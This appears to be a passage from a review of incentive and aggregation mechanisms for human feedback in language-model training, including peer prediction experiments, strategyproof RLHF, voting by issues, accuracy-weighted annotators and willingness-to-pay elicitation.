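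This comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. In the example, honesty is already an equilibrium without any checks, and the extra checks only make it the most profitable one. If annotators don't coordinate on cues, a company could use peer prediction and check fewer answers. Gao and colleagues also count only checks and treat payments as free, which suits grades or virtual points better than wages. And a company that checks answers needs somebody whose judgement it trusts, which brings back the problem of careful people who disagree with an expert about taste.

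Kong and Schoenebeck instead assume that people who put in more effort also know what less careful people will say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa, and someone who knows that it is Maine can usually predict that guess. Their mechanisms let annotators report the low-effort answer along with their own, and pay more for information that the low-effort answer doesn't already contain.

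A simple way to do this for length would be to compare Maya's and Tom's choices on different tasks only when the longer answer has the same label in both tasks. Annotators who always choose the longer answer would then match on all of those pairs too, and their score would fall from 0.5 to 0. Lu and colleagues do something similar when they show the language model a paper's abstract. But the company has to know which cues to remove, or collect enough reports to work them out. One of Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms learns from the reports which information is more valuable, but it needs many tasks.

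### People whose tastes differ from their peers'

The many-task rule protects someone with an uncommon opinion only if her opinion makes it more likely that her peers share it. That condition fails when groups have opposite tastes. If Maya prefers B whenever Tom would prefer A, and A whenever he would prefer B, she scores −0.495 for telling the truth and 0.495 for reversing every answer. The company can't distinguish her from a liar, because their reports are the same.

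Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something stable and cheap. An early adopter may earn more by misreporting her preferences if the rule compares her with two late adopters. They think the assumption of similar tastes is reasonable when people judge the quality of a language model's answers, but that it may fail for political opinions. The rent-cap question is political, and so are many of the questions on which developers most need to hear from minorities.

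One remedy is to compare people with others who are likely to share their views. Chen and colleagues adapt their rule to social networks by paying each person for matching a friend's answer and penalising her for matching a stranger's. They tested it on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, where the question was whether each user listened to Lady Gaga. Honest reports would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones close to zero. But hiring platforms rarely know who an annotator's friends are, and friends can easily agree on their answers in advance.

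## Do people answer more truthfully under these payment rules?

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that people can work out which report pays best and that they expect others to be honest. People may still misreport because they don't understand the rule, gain too little from honesty to care, or expect others to game the rule. The payment may also displace their wish to do the job well, which economists call crowding out. Experimenters can test these explanations by comparing what people report with the information the experimenters gave them.

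### A Halloween game

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In their game, a group of children visits one of two houses, each equally likely. One house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly gets one sweet and tells a clown which kind it is, and the clown pays her based on how her claim compares with the others'. The computer dealt the sweets, so the researchers knew which claims were true.

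Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. The researchers tried four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Games that settled on fixed claims, whatever the sweets | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
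| Matching pays, and pays most for M&M's | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% at most |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
| Unanimous claims pay only 15 cents | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

A fifth group of players got 90 cents per round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under three of the four peer prediction rules.

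Misunderstanding does not explain the results under the first two rules. Players had to pass a quiz before starting, and under the first rule they earned an average of $1.13 per round, more than they would have earned by answering honestly. Some players under the second rule said they deliberately coordinated on gummy bears because those were slightly more common.

Honesty also paid noticeably more than lying, as long as the others were honest. Under the first rule, the clown compares each player's claim with that of one other player, picked at random. Suppose a player in a group of three gets a gummy bear. If both of the others are honest, she can expect about 90 cents for telling the truth and 57 cents for claiming M&M's. But if just one of them always claims M&M's, she can expect more for the lie ($1.04) than for the truth (60 cents).

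The last two rules paid players less for all making the same claim than for being honest, but this didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players' behaviour was close to random, and players earned slightly less than they would have by being honest. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that players may have been unable to decide on a strategy for such a complex rule. Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation here.

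In a review of this field, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) interprets the experiment as evidence that peer prediction makes reports worse. But the players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the comparison changed both the payment rule and players' exposure to others. A better control group would have had flat pay and the same exposure.

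Honesty also took no effort in the game, since a player only had to look at her sweet. An annotator on flat pay can save ten minutes by not reading, so flat pay would probably do worse in annotation than it did here. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to work where answering honestly takes much more effort than answering strategically. They also kept the same players together throughout, which made coordination easier, and they did not test the many-task rule, under which fixed answers earn nothing. On the other hand, their players couldn't communicate, whereas Mechanical Turk workers constantly discuss tasks on online forums.

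### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, removed the other players. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 80%, that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one. They then asked the students to report that chance, so a truthful participant only had to repeat the number.

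The researchers paid for the report with the binarized scoring rule, which many economists now prefer to older scoring rules. It pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8, so that honesty is best even for people who dislike risk. If a participant reports a probability q for red, she wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. If the true probability is p, her overall chance of winning is

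1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The chance of winning is highest when q = p. Everyone was told that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning, but the amount of further information differed across four groups of about 60 students.

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
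| The same, with a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the numbers made nearly twice as many false reports as those who had only the assurance. Their false reports also tended toward 50%. Another group started with only the assurance and saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

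No participant in this experiment could lose money through another's lie, so expectations about other people can't explain the false reports. Confusion about the question explains some of them, because about a fifth of reports were false even when participants saw no numbers. By comparing the groups, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports on chances other than 50% to the task itself. They attribute another 25% to difficulty combining the two chances of winning, since the calculator reduced errors by about that much. They attribute the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. These shares are rough, and the calculator's effect was only borderline significant.

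One such feature is that a false report costs little. If the true chance is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which is worth 8 cents. Because the researchers paid for only a few of the 30 reports, chosen at random, the average loss per report was about half a cent. In return, the participant is more likely to win if the less likely urn comes up. Reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance of winning whichever urn comes up, and some participants said they chose it for that reason.

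Larger prizes would make false reports cost more, but small errors would still cost much less than large ones. Under this rule the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 10 percentage points costs a ninth as much as one of 30. Under other smooth scoring rules, too, the expected payment barely changes near the honest answer. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the older quadratic scoring rule. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among participants who saw the numbers and 25.6% among those who didn't.

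Repeating a number is an unusual task, and incentives might help more when people have to think, so the same students also revised their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. Full information about the payment again increased errors, though by less than in the repetition task. With full information, 33% of the revised estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% for most of the other groups.

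Such errors could also hide differences between groups. In another experiment, 142 students added numbers and then said how likely they were to be the best of four. Among those who saw only the assurance, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the payment numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Danz and colleagues conclude that the incentives hid a real difference in confidence. This is plausible, but chance could also explain the 11-point difference between the two gaps, which has a standard error of about 8 points.

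The main result, the bias toward the centre, is more secure. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed it in their *Replication Report* by reanalysing the same data. This checks the original analysis but doesn't test whether other people would behave the same way.

Paying for beliefs may still be useful despite the experiment's results. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which incentive compatible rules did better than other payment rules, which in turn did better than asking without payment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a more recent online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which suggests that complex incentive compatible rules don't always produce better data than simply asking.

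### Trusting the rule or thinking about peers

Few people could calculate their score under the Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's method of rewarding answers that are more common than people predict. If the method works, it may be because people believe honest answers will raise their score. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, which asked psychologists anonymously whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More of them admitted it under the truth serum than in a control group. Few people would confess to something embarrassing they hadn't done, so the higher rate probably reflects greater honesty, although nobody could check individual answers.

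Recognition questions make truthfulness easier to check. If a survey asks which brands people have heard of and includes an invented one, anyone who claims to know it is mistaken or lying. Weaver and Prelec (2013) used mainly recognition questions to test the method in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. However, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues point out in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that the method relies mathematically on large samples, while earlier research had used only small experiments.

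Asking people to predict others' answers may also help by making them think harder. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for online workers analysing content. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and also had a financial incentive. Most other schemes had weak effects. This result supports combining the two, but workers can become more accurate on a rating task without becoming more honest about their opinions. A worker who imagines other people's answers may simply read more carefully, whether or not she understands how the payment works.

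Lehmann finds only limited and generally weak evidence that such methods make people more truthful. Some of the experiments were uninformative. In a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts, every group recruited on Mechanical Turk had a larger average error than random guessing would have produced, so Lehmann finds no convincing evidence in it either way. He also points out that most of these methods are too complex to explain easily to participants.

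### Does pay crowd out the wish to do well?

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Those who earned more also thought fair pay for their work was higher, so they felt no more motivated than those who earned less. This differs from crowding out, in which pay weakens a motive people already had.

The pay structure did matter. A quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. This need not contradict the theorems in favour of linear pay for annotators, because they concern pay for answers that pass a check, while a quota rewards people for completing a set amount of work. In randomised experiments on the same platform, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) also found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, and that the effect didn't depend much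 on the exact threshold for earning the bonus.

The Halloween game fits crowding out better, since people were mostly honest until the payment rule gave them a reason to strategise. But players who didn't particularly care about being honest would have behaved the same way, because they had nothing to gain by lying under flat pay. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to remove the payment rule again and see whether people went back to telling the truth.

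All of Danz and colleagues' groups could win the same $8, so crowding out by money can't explain the difference between them. Seeing the numbers might still have made participants treat a question about a probability as a bet. To test the incentives on their own, the researchers offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for their beliefs. When the chance of red was 20%, 50.6% of them chose a pair closer to the middle than the one that gave the best chance of winning, and 19.8% chose one closer to the extreme. The payoffs themselves therefore led people away from the choice the theory predicts.

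### Incentive compatible on paper and in practice

Danz and colleagues call a rule behaviourally incentive compatible if it works for real people and not only for the ideal participants in a proof. They propose two minimum requirements. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and most people who see only the payoffs should choose the option that theory says is best for them. The binarized scoring rule fails both. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, they note that auctions, matching algorithms and voting systems also depend on whether such incentives work in practice.

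A company could run the first test on its own annotators by giving a random half the full payment formula, telling the other half only that honest answers pay best, and comparing the two groups' accuracy on golden questions. This would not show whether annotators were honest about their tastes. To test that, the company would need a task in which it knew what each annotator had privately seen, like the sweets in the Halloween game.

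A company could hide the formula, since participants in Pittsburgh did best without it. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, because incentives are supposed to be what makes people honest. The benefit also may not last, since their participants learned from feedback within a few rounds, and annotators who work for months would see many payments. Under peer prediction, a company also can't truthfully promise that honesty always pays best, because that depends on what the other annotators do. It could make that promise if it paid enough for checked answers and a flat rate for the rest.

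It may be better to ask simpler questions with larger differences in pay. Suppose the chance of red is 80% and a participant wins $8 for naming the right urn. Naming red earns $6.40 on average and naming blue earns $1.60. A participant who names blue therefore loses $4.80 on average, compared with 8 cents for misstating a probability by 10 points. This favours asking annotators which answer they prefer over asking exactly how sure they are.

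However, simple questions make annotators decide where to draw the line between two answers. An annotator may find answer B slightly better on balance, but she can report only A or B. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, argue that proofs about peer prediction typically ignore this by assuming that people's information comes in a few distinct types. The Halloween game met that assumption exactly, because a player saw one of two sweets and made one of two claims. Annotation is harder because an annotator's preference can vary in strength.

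None of these experiments asked people to compare a language model's answers. The Prolific study of golden questions did, but it didn't vary the bonus. A more useful trial would assign annotators at random to flat pay, a bonus for golden questions or the many-task rule, and give every group the same information about other people's answers. The comparisons would need to take effort to read, and some would need a misleading cue, such as a worse answer that is longer, to show whether annotators agreed because they read carefully or because they relied on the same cue.

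## What happens when annotators want to steer the model?

Suppose three annotators each rate how cautious a model's medical answers should be, where 0 means blunt and 1 means very cautious. They want 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the developer uses the mean, 0.5. If the third annotator writes 1.7, the mean becomes 0.8, which is what she wants. If the developer uses the median, the setting is 0.4 whether she writes 0.8 or 1.7, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

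Annotators can still steer the mean by misreporting even if the developer rejects numbers above 1. The third annotator would write 1, the first could write 0, and the second 0.2. The mean would then be 0.4, and no annotator could do better by changing only her own number. This setting happens to match the median of their true opinions, but all three reports are false.

An annotator who only compares answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers answer B by 1 picks it about 73% of the time. If she deliberately picks it 98% of the time, the developer will infer that she prefers it by about 4.

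### One annotator against the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what such annotators can do in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, k annotators each compare n pairs of answers. Every answer has d known features, such as warmth or evidence, and each annotator has a weight for each feature. Her reward for an answer is linear, meaning the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. She cares how the finished model behaves, and she may choose answers as if her weights were different. The developer wants to maximize social welfare, defined here as the average of the annotators' true rewards.

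Annotators can manipulate two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. One method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of an answer, then maximises average reward. Suppose Maya cares only about evidence and Tom only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on evidence and 0 on warmth. A is worth 1 to them in total and B only 0.75, so the model learns to give A. But if Maya chooses between answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes evidence, A seems to be worth nothing to her. A's total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the model learns to give B. Maya's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Tom's falls from 0.5 to 0.

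The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. The same lie can work there, because it makes Maya look like the person A would leave worst off.

A single annotator can also destroy almost all the value of a model that maximises average reward. Suppose the developer accepts weights up to 10, and ten annotators give evidence a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. Answer A scores just under 1 for evidence, so it is worth almost 10 to them in total. Answer B has no evidence but scores slightly closer to 1 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. It also has some humour, worth 0.01 to an eleventh annotator who gets nothing from A. She falsely reports a weight of 10 for rhyme and 0 for everything else. The model then chooses B because its reported total is slightly higher than A's, and the true total falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

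Her lie works because she claims to care as much as the other ten combined. If each of them had given evidence a weight of 10, A would have been worth almost 100 in total and the lie would have changed nothing. In the general version of the example, the honest annotators' preferences have to get weaker as the pool grows.

### Why strategyproof training can be so costly

The developer could insist on a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k annotators can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 20% with five annotators and 1% with a hundred.

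The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. It covers voting rules that pick one winner and let voters rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The argument has five steps.

1. Treat each answer as a candidate in an election, and give each its own feature. An annotator's weights can then express any ranking, even though her reward is linear.
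2. Give each annotator a reward of 1 for her first choice, just under 1 for her second, and almost 0 for the rest.
3. Suppose some training method is strategyproof. The answer it selects for each set of rankings defines a voting rule, which must also be strategyproof. By the theorem, this rule is either a dictatorship or never lets more than two options win.
4. If it is a dictatorship, suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. Her favourite wins and gives an average reward of 1/k, while her second choice would have given almost 1.
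5. If only two answers can ever win, suppose all annotators agree that two other answers are better. The winner is worth almost nothing to anybody, so the loss is close to 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later theorem of Gibbard's to extend the result to methods that use chance. They summarise that theorem as allowing only mixtures of dictatorships and rules with two fixed options, but it also allows other rules that depend on one voter, such as a coin toss between her two favourites. In the case they use for the proof, all voters have the same second choice, so the coin toss would achieve about half the best possible welfare, and the proof as written doesn't cover it. The bound still holds for the coin toss, because it does no better than 1/k when the chosen voter's two favourites are worthless to everyone else.

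The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the caution example because annotators there can't rank the settings in every possible order. For instance, someone who wants a setting of 0.8 also prefers 0.5 to 0.3. A developer who wants to use a median in training needs a similar restriction on annotators' preferences.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues put the restriction on the policies available to the developer, where a policy is a way for the model to behave. The average levels of the features must form a box, which means that the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever the levels of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

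1. For each annotator, find the weights that make her clicks most probable.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. It shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).
3. Take the median weight for each feature separately. Each annotator's true weights could be anywhere within her margin, so this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians.
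5. Train the model to follow the policy with the highest score.

This discourages lying because the box limits each feature separately. If the developer knew the weights exactly, the best policy would raise every feature with a positive median weight to its maximum and lower every feature with a negative one to its minimum. Only the sign of the median would matter, so the annotators would in effect hold a majority vote on each feature. If Maya wants more warmth and the median is negative, reporting a larger positive weight won't make it positive. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these votes because each has only two possible results, and the theorem requires at least three.

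With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. An annotator who slightly likes warmth may appear to dislike it because of a few unlucky clicks, so she can gain by exaggerating. With probability at least 1 − δ, her gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

κ·√((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some policy that the developer might train. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. The remaining exaggeration also does not harm welfare, because it makes the sign of her true weight easier to see.

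The guarantee on welfare is that, with similar probability, the loss is at most a constant times

√(d·log(k/δ)/k) + k·C·√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C is large if some annotator's comparisons reveal little about the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If we ignore the logarithms, keeping the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

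The first term relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight as the pool grows. This happens if opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose two-thirds of annotators give warmth a weight of −0.1 and a third give it +0.9. The mean is about +0.23, so average welfare is highest when the model is as warm as possible. The median is −0.1 however many annotators there are, so the algorithm makes the model as cold as possible. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs an assumption about how annotators' opinions are distributed, as well as one about policies.

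### How realistic is the box?

Many qualities of an answer can't vary independently. An answer can't be both as detailed and as brief as possible, and each added warning makes it less reassuring. In their model of faulty rewards, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes compete for limited resources.

When features compete, an annotator can again gain by misreporting her weights, even if the developer uses the median. Suppose the squares of evidence and warmth can't sum to more than 1. Maya gives both a weight of 1, Tom gives evidence 0 and warmth 3, and Priya gives both 3. The median weights are 1 for evidence and 3 for warmth, so the developer chooses about 0.32 of evidence and 0.95 of warmth, which gives Maya a reward of 1.26. If she claims that her weight on evidence is 3, both medians are 3, the developer chooses about 0.71 of each, and her reward rises to 1.41. In a box, where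 each feature has its own limit, she would gain nothing from this claim, because both median weights are already positive and the developer would set both features to their maximum anyway.

The developer also has to know which features matter, and people's rewards have to be linear in them. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other reward functions and restricted sets of policies to future work. For now, their method looks best suited to a few settings that a developer can adjust almost separately, such as how formal the model is and how often it uses lists. Judging a whole answer about rent caps fits their assumptions much less well.

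### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It finds that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote when annotators are decisive, meaning they always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference.

They describe a model's work as a long series of questions with two possible answers each. Under what they call voting by issues, the rule for each question uses only which answer each annotator prefers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. An annotator's total reward is the sum of her rewards on each question, and her vote on one question doesn't affect the others, so voting for the answer she prefers can only help her. She also can't exaggerate, because she can't report how strongly she feels.

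Ordinary RLHF pools all the clicks and ignores who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and giving the answer she would click. Decisive annotators each contribute one full vote, so this procedure is a form of voting by issues. The proof assumes that rewards are linear and that the model will face the same mix of questions as the annotators did.

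Annotators who waver can still gain by exaggerating. If Maya prefers B by 1 and clicks honestly, the procedure gives B in 73% of the cases in which it picks her. She can raise this to 100% by always clicking B. If she prefers B by 4, she already clicks B about 98% of the time, so exaggerating gains her only about 2 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the difference between RLHF and the strategyproof vote shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive.

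The two papers therefore agree. Kleine Buening and colleagues study annotators who waver and can therefore exaggerate. The methods they criticize also estimate how strongly each person feels and compare or add up those strengths, so one annotator can outweigh ten. In pooled RLHF, an annotator can't count for more than her share of the clicks. Both papers get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by dividing one choice among many outcomes into separate choices between two. This doesn't describe a chatbot well, because a chatbot composes its answer from countless possible sentences.

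A vote that ignores how strongly annotators feel can lower total welfare. Suppose 99 annotators prefer A by 0.01 and one prefers B by 10. Choosing B would raise total welfare by about 9, but following a randomly picked annotator gives A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this procedure can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in such cases. The developer can't just ask people how strongly they feel, because everyone would then have a reason to say "very", but payments can make such claims costly.

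The strategyproof rule did better on real preferences than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and in each the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. But they estimated the strength of preferences from each person's own choices. Such estimates can't separate strong preferences from careful clicking, so the welfare figures have the same ambiguity. Even under the strategyproof rule, some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model dataset would have been better off if the model had picked between the answers at random.

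### Giving accurate annotators more influence

A company that trains its model repeatedly can also change how much each annotator counts. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask annotators in each round, for example every week, for the probability that one answer is better than another. The company trains on a weighted average of these probabilities and releases the model. It then learns from customers which answer they preferred, and updates each annotator's weight:

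new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between an annotator's stated probability and the result, which is 1 or 0. α sets how fast weights fall. All weights fall, but those of inaccurate annotators fall faster.

This is a proper scoring rule that rewards annotators with influence instead of money. Suppose an annotator believes that customers will prefer B with probability 0.7. Her average squared error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1 to push the model toward B. With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. An annotator who was always honest would then finish, on average, with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated this way.

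Hao and Duan also prove that the system's total error exceeds that of the best single annotator by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The average excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero, which may not happen when annotators are weighted equally. Their simulations agree with the theory, but use randomly generated annotator preferences and customer verdicts.

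Hao and Duan also claim that the median is not truthful in their setting. This doesn't conflict with the example about caution, because their annotators want something different. They want as much weight as possible over time, but under the median only the annotator whose report is the median has any, so each tries to guess where the middle will be. An annotator who wants the model to favour rent caps may willingly give up future influence to tilt it before an election, and Hao and Duan's result gives her no reason to be honest.

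The rule also depends on customers supplying the right answer. Suppose an annotator is 90% in favour of B, but only 20% of customers prefer it. Her average squared error is 0.65 if she reports her own view, compared with 0.16 if she predicts the customers' view. Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that each annotator expects the result to match her own preference. The rule would suit annotators whose job is to report what a community thinks, but it would discourage those who are there to represent a minority from reporting that minority's view.

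### Do annotators try to steer models?

The evidence that annotators want to steer the model is weak. Hao and Duan cite people who give extreme ratings of 0 or 10 to shift an average, and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, known as "wet bias". These examples make exaggeration plausible, but none involve training an AI system. Forecasters may also overstate the chance of rain because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella.

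In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) expect annotators to become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers, but they argue for this without measuring it. In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues called misreporting "not a major issue for chatbots" at present. They expected it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people openly dispute. A later version omits the remark.

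Steering would be hard to detect even if it were common. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly changed people's preferences between its actions. Labels can therefore shift because annotators' beliefs about the system have changed, even if nobody is trying to influence it. The paper recommends regularly showing annotators the current model's behaviour, which it says may also show them how their preferences affect training. That would help honest annotators judge better, but it would also help annotators who want to steer the model learn which labels have the effect they want.

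A direct test would give annotators a stake in the result. Researchers could assign each participant a preferred setting for a small model, pay her according to how close the trained model comes to it, and compare the mean with the median. Because they assigned the preferences, they would know which reports were false. The test would show whether people can steer a model when they have a reason to, but not how many annotators already have such a reason.

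### How much protection does a large pool give?

A worst-case theorem shows that some set of preferences causes a large loss, but real annotators may not have such preferences. A company may have a thousand annotators with mixed opinions, and the efforts of campaigners on opposite sides may partly cancel out. In pooled RLHF, one person who provides a thousandth of the labels can't change the model much on her own. This is a good reply to the example in which one annotator ruins the model, and the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined support it.

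The reply is weaker when annotators are almost evenly split. Campaigners must make up almost a third of the pool to reverse a 73% majority for B, but only 2% to reverse a 51% majority. Opinion is often closely divided on political questions, where people have the most reason to steer the model.

An annotator can also have more influence than the total size of the pool suggests. If only ten of the thousand annotators compare answers about housing, each has a tenth of the influence on that subject, and more if she can choose her tasks. According to Rawat, a platform's contracting process helps determine whose feedback a developer gets. Opposing campaigners cancel each other out only if the platform recruits them in similar numbers.

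Even when annotators have too little influence on the model to make careful reading worth their time, that influence may be enough to tempt them to lie. Clicking on A takes no longer than clicking on B, so even a slight wish to help a cause could change which one they choose.

Strategyproof rules protect only against manipulation by annotators who act alone. Suppose Maya cares greatly that the model supports rent caps and slightly prefers that it be blunt about medicine. Tom cares greatly that it be cautious about medicine and slightly prefers that it oppose rent caps. Priya wants it to oppose rent caps and be blunt. If all three vote honestly and the majority decides each issue, Priya gets her way on both. If Maya and Tom agree to vote for each other's main concern, the model supports rent caps and is cautious, and both are better off. Annotators who talk on online forums could coordinate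 votes this way, and so could one person with several accounts.

Companies can also weaken the protection. The guarantee for voting by issues holds only if each annotator's weight doesn't depend on her answers. A company breaks this condition when it drops annotators for disagreeing with its staff. An annotator who wants to steer the model then has a reason to agree with the staff wherever she expects a check, so that she stays in the pool, and to give false answers only on the questions she cares about.

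## Can payments show how strongly people care?

When votes are counted without regard to how strongly people feel, the result can badly hurt a few people who have a great deal at stake. Payments could prevent this, because economists have found payment rules under which people do best by stating honestly how much an outcome is worth to them.

### When counting clicks picks the wrong answer

Suppose 100 people use a model. Seventy of them value answer A at 0.3 and answer B at 0, while the other 30 value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average value, 0.30 compared with 0.21 for A.

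Whether clicks reveal how strongly people care depends on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their rewards. If β is 1, everyone sometimes picks the answer they like less, but the 70 who prefer A do so more often than the 30 who prefer B, and B wins about 52% of comparisons. If β is 10, people almost always pick their favourite and A wins about 67%, so the developer is led to the worse answer when annotators are more decisive.

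Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by a method's distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers in the worst case. They prove that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. In the second case, for some populations a method delivers at most a fifth of what was possible, however many users take part. Ordinary RLHF can do much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model must stay close to the starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to the theoretical minimum. A better algorithm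 can therefore avoid part of the loss, but the rest comes from the data.

Comparisons can also mislead when only one party's wishes count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a choice between two models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a benefit worth 100 to the developer. Model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. B wins two comparisons out of three, although A is far better overall.

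One can prove that no training method that uses only judgments of which answer is better can always find the best available model. Two developers might agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would give them both the same model, which may not be the best available for one of them. Repeating the comparisons may not reveal which prompts matter more, since annotators would reject a spelling mistake almost as reliably as a medical error.

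The theorem's standard is demanding because the method must be right for every possible set of priorities. A developer who already knows that medical errors matter more than spelling can give medical prompts more weight. Measuring strength is most useful when she doesn't know the priorities in advance.

### Asking annotators for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, at about $15 an hour. The annotators made more than 25,000 judgements and reported that stating an amount made each one take roughly 6–10% longer. Some judgements in the dataset express value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars.

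An ordinary reward model makes the observed clicks as probable as possible. Whitfill and Slocum instead fit the difference between two rewards to the stated amount w, by minimising the sum of

(r(y') − r(y) − w)².

A mistake on a comparison worth $10 then matters more than a mistake on one worth 10 cents. They adapted direct preference optimization in the same way and compared the result with the usual version.

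In the researchers' most direct test, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on clicks. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which makes a favourable result more likely.

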